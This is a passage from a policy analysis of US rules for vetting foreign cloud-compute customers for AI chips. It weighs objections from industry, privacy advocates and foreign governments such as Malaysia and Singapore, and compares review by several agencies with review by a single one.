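### Objections from industry, privacy and abroad

According to Tan, industry groups object to how broad BIS's power would be. Tan expects cloud providers to do most of the vetting, which would raise their costs. Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. If vetting becomes expensive enough, data centers in Southeast Asia may buy Chinese chips instead, although Chinese manufacturers currently have few to export.

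The CSIS survey gives some support to the worry about lost sales. More than half of the respondents said they had lost business because of licensing delays, and 88 percent said foreign competitors made comparable products. The leading AI chips have fewer substitutes, so customers may wait longer for them. But a cloud provider would lose a customer as soon as the customer found the same chips in another country.

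Privacy is a separate problem. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect confidentiality, though Tan notes that they are technically able to. A provider has to question Americans as well as foreigners to find out who is foreign, so a rule that applied to every account would end anonymous rentals for dissidents, journalists and anyone else with a legitimate reason to stay anonymous. A compute threshold solves most of this, since few of these customers need as many as 760 H100s.

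A shared review committee would give the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies regular access to commercial plans that companies had submitted for vetting, and those agencies might want to use the plans in other investigations. American law already lets the government collect intelligence from cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Congress could limit the committee's use of its files to vetting and enforcement, but foreign companies might not trust that limit.

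Refusing customers could also deprive the United States of intelligence. A Chinese developer that trains its models on American servers may reveal something about its progress, and the United States loses that information if the developer moves to another country. Tan thinks lawmakers should find out how valuable the information is before they cut off access. Outsiders can't judge its value because that assessment is classified.

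Foreign governments have so far reacted to the November rule rather than to any proposal for a joint committee. Malaysia accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has since said the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian workers and has sent two ministers to consult chip manufacturers. He has discussed the issue with Singapore and wants Southeast Asian countries to take a common position, as The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports.

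Singapore has been more cautious. Its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it didn't condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, said her government was discussing the license rules with US officials and was still investigating Megaspeed, a local company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips (Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*).

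These governments could make a cloud review much more effective. Singapore can demand ownership records that an American provider can't, and Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of companies that buy Nvidia's chips so that it can enforce restrictions itself. A review that covered only American data centers would interfere less with these countries' industries, but their governments would still object if the agencies refused their companies without giving reasons.

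### Several agencies or one?

The best argument for a shared decision is that the lead agency has interests of its own. Commerce both promotes and restricts American exports, and its leaders may not want to refuse a customer that will spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Defense has no such reason to approve the customer. The intelligence agencies may know that a refusal would lose them a source of information, and State may know that it would end a foreign government's cooperation against smuggling. If these departments can only comment, Commerce can ignore their advice when it is inconvenient.

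*Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies report on export controls after the Cold War, argued that the relevant agencies should keep a strong voice in policy. Shared review can also let another department revive a shelved case. Under the 1995 order, the Secretary of Commerce must put a license matter before the board of department heads if the head of another department asks. The ICTS rules have no equivalent, so when Commerce held back its plans against the Chinese carriers, no other department could demand a vote.

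The main argument for a single agency is accountability. If Orlin waits five months for an answer, or is approved and turns out to work for a drone maker, Congress should be able to call one official to explain it. One agency can publish one set of criteria and keep one file on each customer. It can also hire its own engineers and ask for intelligence reports without giving other departments a veto. Most cloud customers will be harmless, and a vote among four or nine agencies would not improve the review of those customers.

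In 2010 the Obama administration announced plans to move all export licensing to a single agency, with a single control list and computer system. By 2013 it had made progress on the list and the computer system but had not made a specific proposal for the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2013). Creating the agency would have required Congress's approval, and State, Defense and Commerce would each have had to give up authority. A new agency for cloud customers would be easier to create because no department yet has licensing authority over them, at least for American data centers.

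Export licensing already combines the two ideas to some extent. Commerce makes the ordinary decisions, and another department has to use a senior official's time to challenge one. But the deadlines constrain the other departments more than Commerce. A department that misses its 30-day deadline loses its say, while Commerce faces no consequence for missing the 90-day limit, and the order gives applicants no right to enforce that limit in court. A congressional bill on license delays covers the reporting of processing times. For cloud customers, Congress could go further by requiring any case that Commerce doesn't decide on time to go straight to the assistant secretaries for a vote.
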